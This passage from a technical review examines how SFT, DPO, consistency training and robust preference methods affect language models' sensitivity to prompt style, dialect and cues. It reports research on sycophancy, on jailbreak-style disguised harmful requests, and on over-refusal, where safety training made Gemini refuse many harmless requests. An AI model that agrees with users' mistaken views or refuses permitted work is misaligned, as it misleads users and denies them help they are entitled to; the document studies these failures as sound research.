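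They confirmed one cause by retraining. About 250 SFT examples reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. From these, Tülu 3 had learned to reject true claims in the same format too, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of the 250 examples, or adding examples that accept true claims, reduced the problem.

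Commercial models show similar behaviour. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 simple sums in different wordings, 20 times each. It answered no every time to "Is 2+5 equal to 7?" but never answered no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They could not trace this to particular examples, as they had with Tülu 3.

To find out what later training does to such habits, Murray and colleagues followed three of them through Tülu 3's checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The model tended to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian, to write code without any introduction when a prompt contained "Write a Python function", and to give a particular type of solution when a maths question had an elaborate framing. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but the habits generally didn't disappear. The researchers suggest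 that the features favoured in the DPO pairs might explain the changes.

These results are good evidence that SFT can make a model depend on surface form. They are weaker evidence that SFT matters more than DPO, because Murray and colleagues searched only the SFT data for causes. With that method, they would have struggled to explain a habit that came from the preference pairs.

Some evidence also suggests that pretraining is not the main source of sensitivity to such cues. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined seven biases in which a cue in the prompt can sway a model's answer. All seven showed up clearly in the internal activity of models after SFT and preference tuning. In base models, only the tendency to follow an answer suggested by the user showed up clearly. These results don't separate the effects of SFT from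 those of DPO.

### Parallels in values and safety

Studies of other behaviour also find that SFT has more influence than the stages after it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2026) applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models. The two versions of each model scored similarly on several safety tests, including how often they refused harmless requests. The team warns against extending the finding to other model families, and the tests did not measure sensitivity to style.

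Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the positions models took on topics such as immigration. In a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, SFT on real chat conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. DPO on UltraFeedback then shifted the model's positions on three topics by at most 13 points.

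Bhatia and colleagues' explanation complicates the case for earlier training. They found that the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback express similar values and differ mainly in style, such as length and tone. When they built new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO changed the model's values much more, especially when the model already tended to take the chosen position. So DPO's small effect on values came largely from the data. Because UltraFeedback's pairs differ mainly in style, DPO on that dataset should have a larger effect on style, though they did not test this.

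### Large effects behind a small average

A small average effect can hide large effects in particular models. In DiaLLM's nine targeted runs, DPO lowered the VALUE score by only 1.5 points on average, but the average change was a fall of 4.0 points for Qwen, a fall of 2.2 for Gemma and a rise of 1.8 for Llama. The direction was the same in all three runs within each family, which makes random variation a less likely explanation, although each family's runs started from the same pretrained checkpoint.

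In the untargeted runs, DPO caused bigger changes on a different test, in which the model classifies a text as British, American or generic English. Qwen's score rose slightly, from 64.9 to 65.8, but Llama's fell from 59.3 to 50.4 and Gemma's from 26.4 to 13.7. The GLUE–VALUE gap for the same models barely changed, so a model can become much worse at recognising a dialect with little change in its measured gap in understanding.

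The preference stage may also introduce its own bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American English than on matched texts in mainstream English, and frequently scored the African American English texts lower. If developers use such a reward model to label preference pairs, the labels will favour mainstream English too often, and DPO will have a consistent difference in dialect to learn from. This last step is an inference, but if it is correct, DPO could create a gap between the dialects even if SFT had left none.

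## The view that training pairs can teach invariance

Ordinary DPO never compares a model's answers to two versions of the same prompt, so developers who want style invariance may have to train for it directly. On this view, preference pairs are well suited to this because a developer can choose two answers that differ only in the damage done by a change in the prompt's style. Such pairs are meant to remove a sensitivity to prompt style that the model already has, while style-matched pairs only avoid teaching a new bias.

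### Building a pair from a restyled prompt

The developer starts with a prompt that the model answers well and rewrites it in another style. Suppose the model answers "Jupiter" when asked in plain English which planet is the largest, but "Saturn" when asked in heavy slang. The preference pair is then the slang prompt with "Jupiter" as the chosen answer and "Saturn" as the rejected one. The model generates both answers, so nobody has to write them.

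A short calculation shows what DPO aims for with such pairs. Write x for the plain prompt and x̃ for the restyled one. Suppose that in every pair the reference model wrote the chosen answer in response to x and the rejected answer in response to x̃. The labels then follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a reward equal to the log of an answer's probability after x divided by its probability after x̃. Putting that reward into DPO's closed-form solution gives

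$$\pi^{*}(y|\tilde x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|\tilde x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|\tilde x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With beta at 1, the terms for the restyled prompt cancel, and the tuned model answers the restyled prompt exactly as the reference model answered the plain one. A smaller beta overshoots. If the reference model is right 80% of the time in plain English and 60% in slang, a beta of 1 raises its accuracy in slang to 80%, and a beta of 0.5 raises it to 91%.

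Overshooting does harm when slang had improved the model's answers. If the model was right 60% of the time in plain English and 80% in slang, a beta of 1 lowers the slang figure to 60%, a beta of 0.5 lowers it to 36%, and the common default of 0.1 would lower it almost to zero. Real training usually stops well short of this theoretical optimum, but unfiltered pairs could still replace one dependence on style with the opposite one. Keeping only the pairs in which the plain answer is right and the restyled answer is wrong avoids this, but requires checking the answers.

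### Matching outputs or activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO on pairs of this kind with consistency training, which trains a model to behave the same way on two versions of a prompt. In the main tests, one version added a cue, such as the user's opinion, but the wording of the question stayed the same, so the results are indirect evidence about style.

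Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) is a form of consistency training that matches outputs. The model first answers the prompt without the cue, and SFT then trains it to reproduce that answer when the cue is present. The average loss is lowest when the model answers the prompt with the cue exactly as it originally did without it, so BCT has no beta to set and does not overshoot. Irpan and colleagues describe DPO on the matching pairs as a variant of BCT that also pushes the model away from its current bad answer.

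The other form matches the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while reading the prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises the squared distance between the activations h for the two versions, averaged over layers l and token positions t:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x)-h_{\mathrm{init},t,l}(x)\big\|^{2}$$

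The second term comes from a frozen copy of the original model. Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work. They ran the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on questions with a misleading cue and replaced its activations with those from the same questions without the cue. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without this change. When they replaced the activations in only one layer, it did so 65% of the time.

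The main experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In the training prompts, the user asked a multiple-choice question and said they preferred one of the wrong answers. The test used questions from MMLU, a broad exam that was not part of the training data. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested, as a percentage.

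| Model | Before training | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 70.4 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 62.1 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

DPO improved all four Gemma models, so preference pairs can reduce sensitivity to a cue. It was the best method for the smallest model, but both forms of consistency training beat it on the other four, and it made Gemini 13 points worse. Gemini may have got worse because it already resisted the cue most of the time. In many of its pairs, both answers may have made the same choice, leaving only accidental differences in wording for DPO to train on. Irpan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They searched over learning rates for each method, and a different beta might also have changed DPO's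 results.

The three methods had little effect on general capability. On MMLU questions without the cue, DPO changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.5 points, BCT by between −1.2 and +1.8, and ACT by between −2.5 and +1.9. The source of the target answers mattered much more. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini to reproduce answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. A developer who takes the chosen answers from another model may lose more capability than the added consistency is worth.

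The two forms of consistency training also work differently inside the network. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, BCT made the outputs more consistent but moved the activations for the two versions of a prompt further apart. Researchers who measure invariance only in a model's outputs, or only in its activations, may therefore miss a change in the other.

### Training on answers the model writes now

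BCT and standard DPO both learn from a fixed set of answers. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that training on fixed answers leads models to memorise the surface forms in the training data. Their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), is an online method. The model under training writes an answer y to the prompt with the cue, and a frozen copy of the original model, π_T, scores each token of that answer as if it had received the prompt without the cue. The loss for token t is

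$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,\tilde x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{T}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})$$

If the cue leads the model to give a token 60% probability where the frozen copy gives it 20%, the loss for that token is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token less likely. The total loss, averaged over the model's own answers, is a KL divergence, which is zero when the cue makes no difference.

Han and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. Training gpt-oss-20b with BCT to resist sycophancy lowered its scores on three benchmarks of science, maths and instruction following by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the original. Irpan and colleagues found no such drop from BCT, but they used different models and switched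 off Gemini's reasoning.

These results favour training on fresh answers, but they don't establish that BCT memorises surface forms. The sycophancy test used new questions with cues in the same format as in training, so it could not distinguish memorising a cue's wording from other kinds of poor generalisation. OPCT also takes more compute, because the model has to write new answers throughout training. Han and colleagues did not compare OPCT with DPO.

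### Choosing what to match

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) introduced two methods alongside BCT and ACT in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. One matches the activations inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The other matches attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

No method was best at everything. Averaged over five models, the two new methods reduced sycophancy bias much more than BCT did. BCT was better when the bad behaviour developed over a whole answer or conversation. For example, Gemma 3 27B tends to write replies that resemble distress when a user repeatedly rejects its work. BCT almost eliminated these replies, while all three methods that match internal states made them more common.

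The internal methods are harder to apply to changes of style than output matching and DPO, because they compare the two prompts at the tokens that both contain. This works when someone adds "I think the answer is B" to an otherwise unchanged question, but a paraphrase or a dialect version may share few tokens with the original. ACT uses only the stretch of identical text at the end of the two prompts, which for a fully reworded prompt could be only the end-of-prompt marker. Output matching and DPO don't need shared tokens.

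### Preparing for a range of shifts

In all of these methods, a developer has to choose the changes in advance. Distributionally robust optimisation instead prepares a model for a whole set of possible changes. Write z for a training example, consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label, and U for a set of data distributions close to the training data. The aim is the model with the lowest loss on the worst distribution in the set:

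$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P\in U}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell_\theta(z)\big]$$

The kind of robustness depends on which distributions U contains. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) defines U in two ways. In KLDPO, U contains every distribution within a certain KL divergence of the data. In practice, this method gives each pair a weight that grows exponentially with its loss. WDPO instead defines U by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another. In practice, it adds a penalty when small changes to the input would change the loss sharply.

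Both definitions cover prompts, answers and labels together, but the main experiments change only what people prefer. In one experiment, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues trained GPT-2 mostly to prefer texts expressing fear, then tested it on preferences that shifted gradually towards anger. DPO got worse as the preferences shifted, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. This supports using WDPO and KLDPO when preferences change, but gives little evidence about whether they help when a user asks for the same thing in different words.

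Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, guards against wrong labels. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-\ell_\theta(z)/\beta')\big]$$

Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, on the assumption that they may be mislabelled, and a smaller β′ reduces their weight further. KLDPO gives these pairs more weight. For example, if one pair has a loss of 0.4, another has a loss of 1.4, and the weighting parameter is 1 in both methods, KLDPO gives the second pair 73% of the total weight and Dr. DPO gives it 27%.

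*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also concentrates on labels. Its method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first answer, and shifts q by up to √(ρq(1−q)) in the direction that raises the loss. If q is 0.7, ρ is 0.1 and the model already favours the first answer, training uses 0.56 instead of 0.7. If q is 0.99, it uses 0.96. The model therefore learns to be less confident where people disagree. Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that the prompts and answers are reliable, and when every label is a plain yes or no, DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO.

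*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) treats three kinds of shift separately. For labels, it adds a penalty of ρ times the margin whenever the margin is positive, which makes the best margin log((1−ρ)/ρ) instead of infinity, or 2.2 when ρ is 0.1. For groups of users or topics, it gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. For prompts, it searches for a small change to the prompt's embedding (the list of numbers that represents its tokens) that raises the loss as much as possible. The model then trains on the altered prompt with the same two answers and the same label.

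| Method | Shift it mainly guards against | Included in the synonym test below |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | Wrong labels | Yes |
| WDPO | Changed preferences; small changes to prompts and answers in principle | Yes |
| KLDPO | Changed preferences | No |
| DPO-PRO | Wrong, uncertain or changed preference labels | No |
| TPO | Labels, group proportions and prompts | Yes |

### Why robustness to labels is not robustness to style

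If a dataset has perfect labels but contains only standard English, a method that guards against wrong labels has nothing to correct, and the model can still fail on dialect. KLDPO has a related limit, because it can only reweight pairs already in the dataset. A distribution that includes a dialect absent from the data has infinite KL divergence from the data distribution, so it lies outside U however large the developer makes U.

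Guarding against wrong labels could make a model worse at handling unfamiliar style. If 2% of the pairs are in dialect and the model orders them wrongly, they have a high loss, as mislabelled pairs do. Dr. DPO would reduce the influence of both kinds of pair and KLDPO would increase it, because the loss alone does not distinguish them. This argument follows from the formulas, as Wu and colleagues did not set out to test style.

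TPO's treatment of prompts comes closest to style invariance, because it requires the same preference after a change to the prompt. But that change is only a small movement in the embedding, whereas a paraphrase can change the number of words and their order. Jian and Yang acknowledge this limit and leave paraphrasing to future work.

They did test one very mild rewording, replacing at most one word per prompt with a synonym, drawing on a list of six words such as "happy" and "afraid". Each prompt was the first four tokens of a short social-media text about an emotion. The scores below are the percentage of pairs in which the model favoured the right answer.

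| Model | DPO, original | DPO, synonyms | DPO gap | TPO, original | TPO, synonyms | TPO gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 86.87 | 83.17 | 3.70 | 86.95 | 85.47 | 1.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.60 | 77.38 | 1.22 | 79.69 | 80.34 | −0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.75 | 87.81 | 0.94 | 90.57 | 89.14 | 1.43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.24 | 86.20 | −0.96 | 90.55 | 91.05 | −0.50 |

TPO was more accurate than DPO on the changed prompts for all four models. Its style gap was about 2 points smaller for the Qwen models but about half a point larger for the Llama models. Most of the Llama models' gain came from better accuracy overall. For the two smallest models, scores on the changed prompts had standard deviations of roughly 0.2 to 1 point over three runs, so only the larger differences are informative.

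Jian and Yang also ran Dr. DPO and WDPO on the two smallest models. Dr. DPO had a smaller gap than DPO in both, but only because it lost more accuracy on the original prompts than on the changed ones. WDPO had almost no gap in either model. On the changed prompts, it beat DPO by 1.9 points for Qwen and matched it for Llama. This modestly supports the idea that penalising sensitivity to small changes helps with wording, since WDPO has no component just for prompts. However, swapping one word in a four-token prompt is a much smaller change than switching register or dialect.

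### Carrying over to changes not seen in training

Training for invariance is much more useful if it works for styles that the developer did not think of. In both sycophancy studies, consistency training carried over to new questions with a familiar kind of cue. Evidence on new kinds of cue comes mainly from Gautam and colleagues.

In one of their tests, a prompt contained harmless-looking biographical facts about a notorious historical figure. Such facts can lead a model to answer as if it were that person. They trained a model to ignore facts about one figure and tested it on 44 figures, 43 of them new. When the facts came before the question, BCT stopped the model from adopting any of the identities, but none of the methods worked when the facts came after it. The order of a text is part of its surface form, so the learned invariance clearly did not extend to this change of layout.

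Gautam and colleagues did test paraphrase. They began with models that behaved badly mainly when a particular instruction appeared before the conversation, then used BCT to train each model to answer with the instruction as it had answered without it. Bad behaviour fell below the baseline even when they paraphrased the instruction or only hinted at it. This is encouraging for style, but the model should ignore that instruction completely, whereas a restyled question still contains everything the model needs to answer.

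Results were mixed when the training and test cues were of different kinds. The table shows three versions of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, each trained for one problem. Lower scores are better, and the sycophancy score is relative to the untrained model.

| Trained to resist | Sycophancy | Disguised harmful requests | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 |
| Sycophancy (feed-forward matching) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 |
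| Disguised harmful requests (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Training on disguised harmful requests more than halved sycophancy, although the model had seen no examples of it. The same training did not improve the score on disguised harmful requests, so it is unclear what the model had learned. Training against frustration made the model comply with far more harmful requests. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response when it ought to refuse. They conclude that training on one problem also helps with another when both need the same correction, but can make the other worse when it needs the opposite correction.

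By that reasoning, training on misspelt prompts might help with slang, since in both cases the model should respond to the request regardless of how it is written. To test this guess, a developer would have to leave whole styles out of training and measure the style gap on them.

### Losing sensitivity that users want

A model trained to ignore irrelevant cues may also start to ignore relevant ones. Irpan and colleagues name this risk and say their tests were not exhaustive. Their results on harmful requests show a related drawback. They trained models only on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered despite refusing the plain versions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO cut the success rate of disguised requests in one test from 67.8% to 3.5%, and BCT cut it to 2.9%.

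Both methods also made Gemini refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones in style. On a set of 105 such requests, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 63.8% after DPO and to 73.1% after BCT. ACT kept the share at 95.2%, but it reduced the success rate of disguised requests only to 52.2%. The refusals of harmless requests probably arose because every disguised prompt in the training data had a refusal as its target, so the model could lower its loss by treating the disguise itself as a reason to refuse instead of learning to ignore it.

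The obvious remedy is to include harmless requests written in the same styles as the harmful ones, with helpful answers as the targets, so that style no longer predicts refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect a suitable mixture of data to reduce the problem, but they left such data out to compare the methods in isolation.

Pairs built from restyled prompts carry a similar risk for tone. Suppose someone writes in Nigerian English, and the model replies in Nigerian English but gets a fact wrong. Its answer to the plain version of the prompt is correct and in standard English. Using that as the chosen answer teaches the model to correct the fact, but also to stop replying in Nigerian English. If most pairs are like this, the model may learn the change of dialect more readily than the correction, as can happen with any preference data.

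A better pair would keep both answers in Nigerian English and change only the fact, so that the dialect gives no signal about which answer is preferred. This takes more work, because someone has to rewrite the chosen answer and check that its meaning has not changed. The developer also has to decide which differences between the two answers a user would want to keep.

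## Models tuned in one register and used in another

Few developers build preference pairs that teach style invariance. Most run DPO on whatever preference data they have, often in a single register, and people then use the model in other registers. In the most thorough test of this, DPO on informal text made a model much better at handling formal text, but improved its handling of informal text even more.

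*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares SFT with five preference-tuning methods on two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Three of the methods are offline: DPO, KTO (which learns from single answers marked good or bad) and ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model). The other two, PPO and GRPO, are online.

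### From Reddit posts to news articles

In their main test, Karouzos and colleagues used about 92,000 preference pairs to train the models to summarise Reddit posts. They then tested the models on new Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which call for more formal summaries. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each summary with a human one. A model's win rate is the percentage of its summaries that GPT-5-nano judged better. Unlike Rafailov and colleagues' similar test, this one includes a news score for the SFT model, so it can be used to measure DPO's effect. The table gives win rates for Llama.

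| Training on Reddit data | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| DPO without SFT | 85.17 | 38.29 | 46.88 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |

DPO raised the SFT model's win rate by 30 points on Reddit and 22 points on news, so the gap between the two grew by about 8 points. Whether the model became less robust depends on the measure. The news win rate rose slightly as a share of the Reddit win rate, from 0.61 to 0.65. But the odds of winning rose sixfold on Reddit (from 1.5 to 8.9) and only about 2.5 times on news (from 0.56 to 1.39).

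The DPO model is a better choice than the SFT model for summarising news. But about a quarter of the improvement on Reddit did not carry over to news, so DPO did fit the model to its training data to some extent.

Without SFT, the DPO model scored 5 points lower on Reddit and 20 points lower on news. SFT therefore helped much more on the unfamiliar text, even though it used only Reddit data. This fits the view that earlier training largely determines how well a model performs when the style changes.

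The gap between a model's win rates on Reddit and on news is a poor measure of how closely it fits the Reddit register. When Karouzos and colleagues did Llama's SFT on news articles instead, it still won more often on Reddit (66.20%) than on news (54.90%), probably because the human summaries of Reddit posts are easier to beat. The change in the gap after DPO is more informative, because the human summaries are the same before and after.

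The subject matter in this test also changes along with the style, and the average prompt grows from 310 tokens to 760. People may want different things from a news summary too, so preferences probably shift along with the prompts. Jian and Yang treat these two shifts separately. Some of the 8-point increase may therefore have causes other than register.

### The same method from different starting points

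Karouzos and colleagues also varied the SFT and DPO data. Some runs used synthetic pairs, in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the chosen summary and the rejected summary was the original human one. The table shows Llama's win rates before and after DPO, and the effect on the gap, calculated from those rates.

| SFT data | DPO data | Reddit | News | Effect of DPO on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
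| Reddit | Reddit | 59.57 → 89.87 | 36.07 → 58.09 | +8.28 |
| Synthetic Reddit | Synthetic Reddit | 72.41 → 90.52 | 44.15 → 62.88 | −0.62 |
| News | Reddit | 66.20 → 67.83 | 54.90 → 56.82 | −0.29 |
| News, then Reddit | Reddit | 67.23 → 91.88 | 56.40 → 65.56 | +15.49 |
| Synthetic news | Synthetic news | 95.70 → 95.79 | 83.37 → 78.50 | +4.96 |

DPO's effect on the gap between the Reddit and news scores ranged from −0.6 to +15.5 points. DPO on synthetic Reddit pairs raised both scores by nearly the same amount. After SFT on news alone, DPO on Reddit pairs hardly changed either score. When a stage of Reddit SFT was added before DPO, the same pairs raised the Reddit score by 25 points and the news score by 9.

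Training a model with DPO on the register people will use doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In the last row, DPO on synthetic news pairs lowered the news score by almost 5 points. SFT on the same data had already given the best news score in the table.

The order of SFT stages mattered about as much as DPO did. Llama scored 56.40% on news after SFT on news and then Reddit, but only 35.22% when the order was reversed. Surprisingly, finishing with news gave the worse score. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the late switch made the model lose some of its skill at summarising.

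Olmo 3's base model scored almost the same on Reddit (41.78%) and news (39.14%). After SFT on news followed by DPO on Reddit pairs, it scored 91.00% on Reddit and 60.40% on news, a gap of 30.60 points, compared with only 11 points for Llama after the same sequence. When SFT mixed Reddit and news before the same DPO stage, Olmo scored 87.78% and 66.90%, still a gap of about 21 points. Both tuned Olmo models nonetheless scored far higher on news than the base model.

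### Offline and online training

DPO, GRPO and PPO all scored between 58% and 60% on news, and DPO scored much higher than the other two on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the source data, and DPO's gap of 31.78 points is far larger than GRPO's 3.79. But GRPO's gap was small because it gained only 3 points on Reddit, and PPO's was negative because its Reddit score fell by 15 points, to slightly below that of the base model. The news scores therefore give less reason than the gaps do to prefer online training.

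There is still something to explain, because GRPO improved the news score by nearly 23 points while barely changing the Reddit score. For each prompt, GRPO has the model write a group of answers, scores them with a reward model, and calculates how far each reward r is above or below the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

If four summaries earn rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, their values of A are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last summary more likely and the first less likely. The model then writes new summaries, so the comparisons change as it learns. DPO reuses the same pairs, and Karouzos and colleagues argue that every step strengthens whatever separates chosen from rejected answers in that fixed set. GRPO's reward model was also trained on Reddit preferences, so it can pass on their biases, but it scores answers that the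 current model writes.

A simple example shows why online training could preserve a model's range of styles. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual style 30% of the time, correctly in a rare style 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Online training that rewards only correctness can remove the wrong answers and leave the two styles in a ratio of 30 to 1. The KL divergence from the original model is then log(1/0.31), or about 1.2. If a fixed dataset contains correct answers only in the rare style, a model that learns to reproduce them exactly is also always correct, but it no longer uses its usual style, and its divergence is log(1/0.01), or about 4.6.

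Two studies of forgetting support the idea that the source of the answers matters. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared two online methods with SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, on science questions. The online methods reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the base model. SimPO learns from bad answers as well as good ones, so a lack of bad examples can't explain the difference.

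*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage to training on the model's own answers, rather than to a KL penalty or the way reinforcement learning calculates its updates. SFT greatly reduced forgetting when the model generated new answers at every pass through the data, but using only the initial model's answers was not enough. Developers who use DPO might get some of the benefit by refreshing their preference pairs during training.

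These studies measured how much a model forgets, which is only indirectly related to how well it handles a new register. Training on the model's own answers also doesn't always prevent losses, since PPO did this and still lost 15 points on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop partly to PPO's well-known instability.

A small experiment on audio equalisation shows the difference more starkly. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* tested whether models kept to a required output format on prompts unlike those in training. DPO failed when beta was low, whereas GRPO kept to the format every time, even with beta at zero. The paper attributes DPO's failure to the lack of supervision for answers outside its fixed pairs. However, GRPO's reward also penalised every format error, so the result shows the value of direct feedback on the desired property.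 A reward model that ignores register would give no such feedback on style.

Training settings may also explain part of the difference in the summary test. Karouzos and colleagues give two different learning rates for DPO, one equal to GRPO's and the other ten times as high. If the higher rate is right, DPO may have specialised more because its training updates were larger. A fairer comparison would stop training with DPO and GRPO at the same Reddit score and then compare their news scores.

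### From engineering questions to cooking questions

A second test kept the task the same. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on answers from AskEngineers, a Reddit forum, and tested it on questions from AskCulinary, a forum about cooking. Results differed little between the two forums, whatever the training method. However, the ordinary judge scored only helpfulness, so it could miss an answer that treated a cooking question as an engineering problem.

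When someone asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model explained at length how the vegetables soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. Karouzos and colleagues considered this an engineer's answer. To catch such cases, they wrote new instructions for the judge to look for a professional cook's manner and common kitchen terms, and to mark down technical jargon. The table shows win rates on cooking questions under the original and new instructions.

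| Training | Ordinary judge | Judge minding the domain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on engineering | 60.08 | 57.06 | −3.02 |
| SFT, then DPO, on engineering | 61.45 | 57.62 | −3.83 |
| SFT on cooking | 64.94 | 61.45 | −3.49 |
| SFT on both | 60.68 | 60.24 | −0.44 |
| SFT on both, then DPO on engineering | 58.80 | 60.94 | +2.14 |
| SFT, then DPO, on synthetic cooking data | 75.52 | 79.00 | +3.48 |

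The new instructions lowered the scores of both engineering-trained models by 3 to 4 points. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that the models kept an engineering style. But the model trained by SFT on real cooking answers also lost 3.5 points. The forum's users are often amateurs, so the judge may have penalised ordinary forum writing as much as engineering language.

DPO made little difference in either case. The DPO model's score fell only 0.8 points more than the SFT model's, and it was still slightly higher under the new instructions. Differences this small are hard to interpret. In a check of the ordinary judge, people agreed with its choices 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another.

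### Variety in what a model writes

DPO could also fit a model to one register by narrowing the range of answers it gives. To measure this, Karouzos and colleagues had the Llama models write 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles. They converted every summary into a list of numbers, e, that represents its meaning, and calculated

$$D=1-\text{average of }\cos(e_i,e_j)\text{ over all pairs of summaries}$$

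D is zero if all the summaries have the same meaning, and rises as their meanings differ more. A separate score for variety of wording counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens, with a correction for length. All the models in this table were trained on Reddit data.

| Training | Variety of meaning | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| SFT, then KTO | 0.41 | 0.76 |
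| SFT, then ORPO | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.21 | 0.63 |

DPO roughly halved the variety of meaning. PPO reduced it further, and both online methods reduced the variety of wording more than DPO did, so online training was not a reliable way to preserve variety. For summaries, less variety of meaning can be an improvement, because 16 accurate summaries of one article ought to agree on the main facts.

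The training data could have a larger effect than the method. After training on synthetic news pairs, both the SFT and DPO models scored only 0.07 for variety of meaning. About 10% of the DPO model's summaries followed a stock pattern that began with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of human summaries. The share was nearly the same in the 70-billion-parameter model's summaries. The DPO model had learned that model's habits along with its skill at summarising, and the judge still gave it high scores.

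### What each training stage contributes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures how much outputs vary in meaning at 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, across 15 tasks. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

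| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss in both lines that used it. DPO then removed 23 of the remaining 62 percentage points in the Instruct models, but only 4 of the remaining 38 in the Think models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data. Only two models had written the Think examples, so those answers were already very similar, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. On their account, DPO has little left to narrow in a model that SFT has already narrowed.

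The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the SFT data, because the Instruct models started from the Think SFT checkpoint and their DPO data also included conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. But the results rule out a fixed DPO effect. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO even increased the Instruct model's variety, from 0.105 to 0.141.

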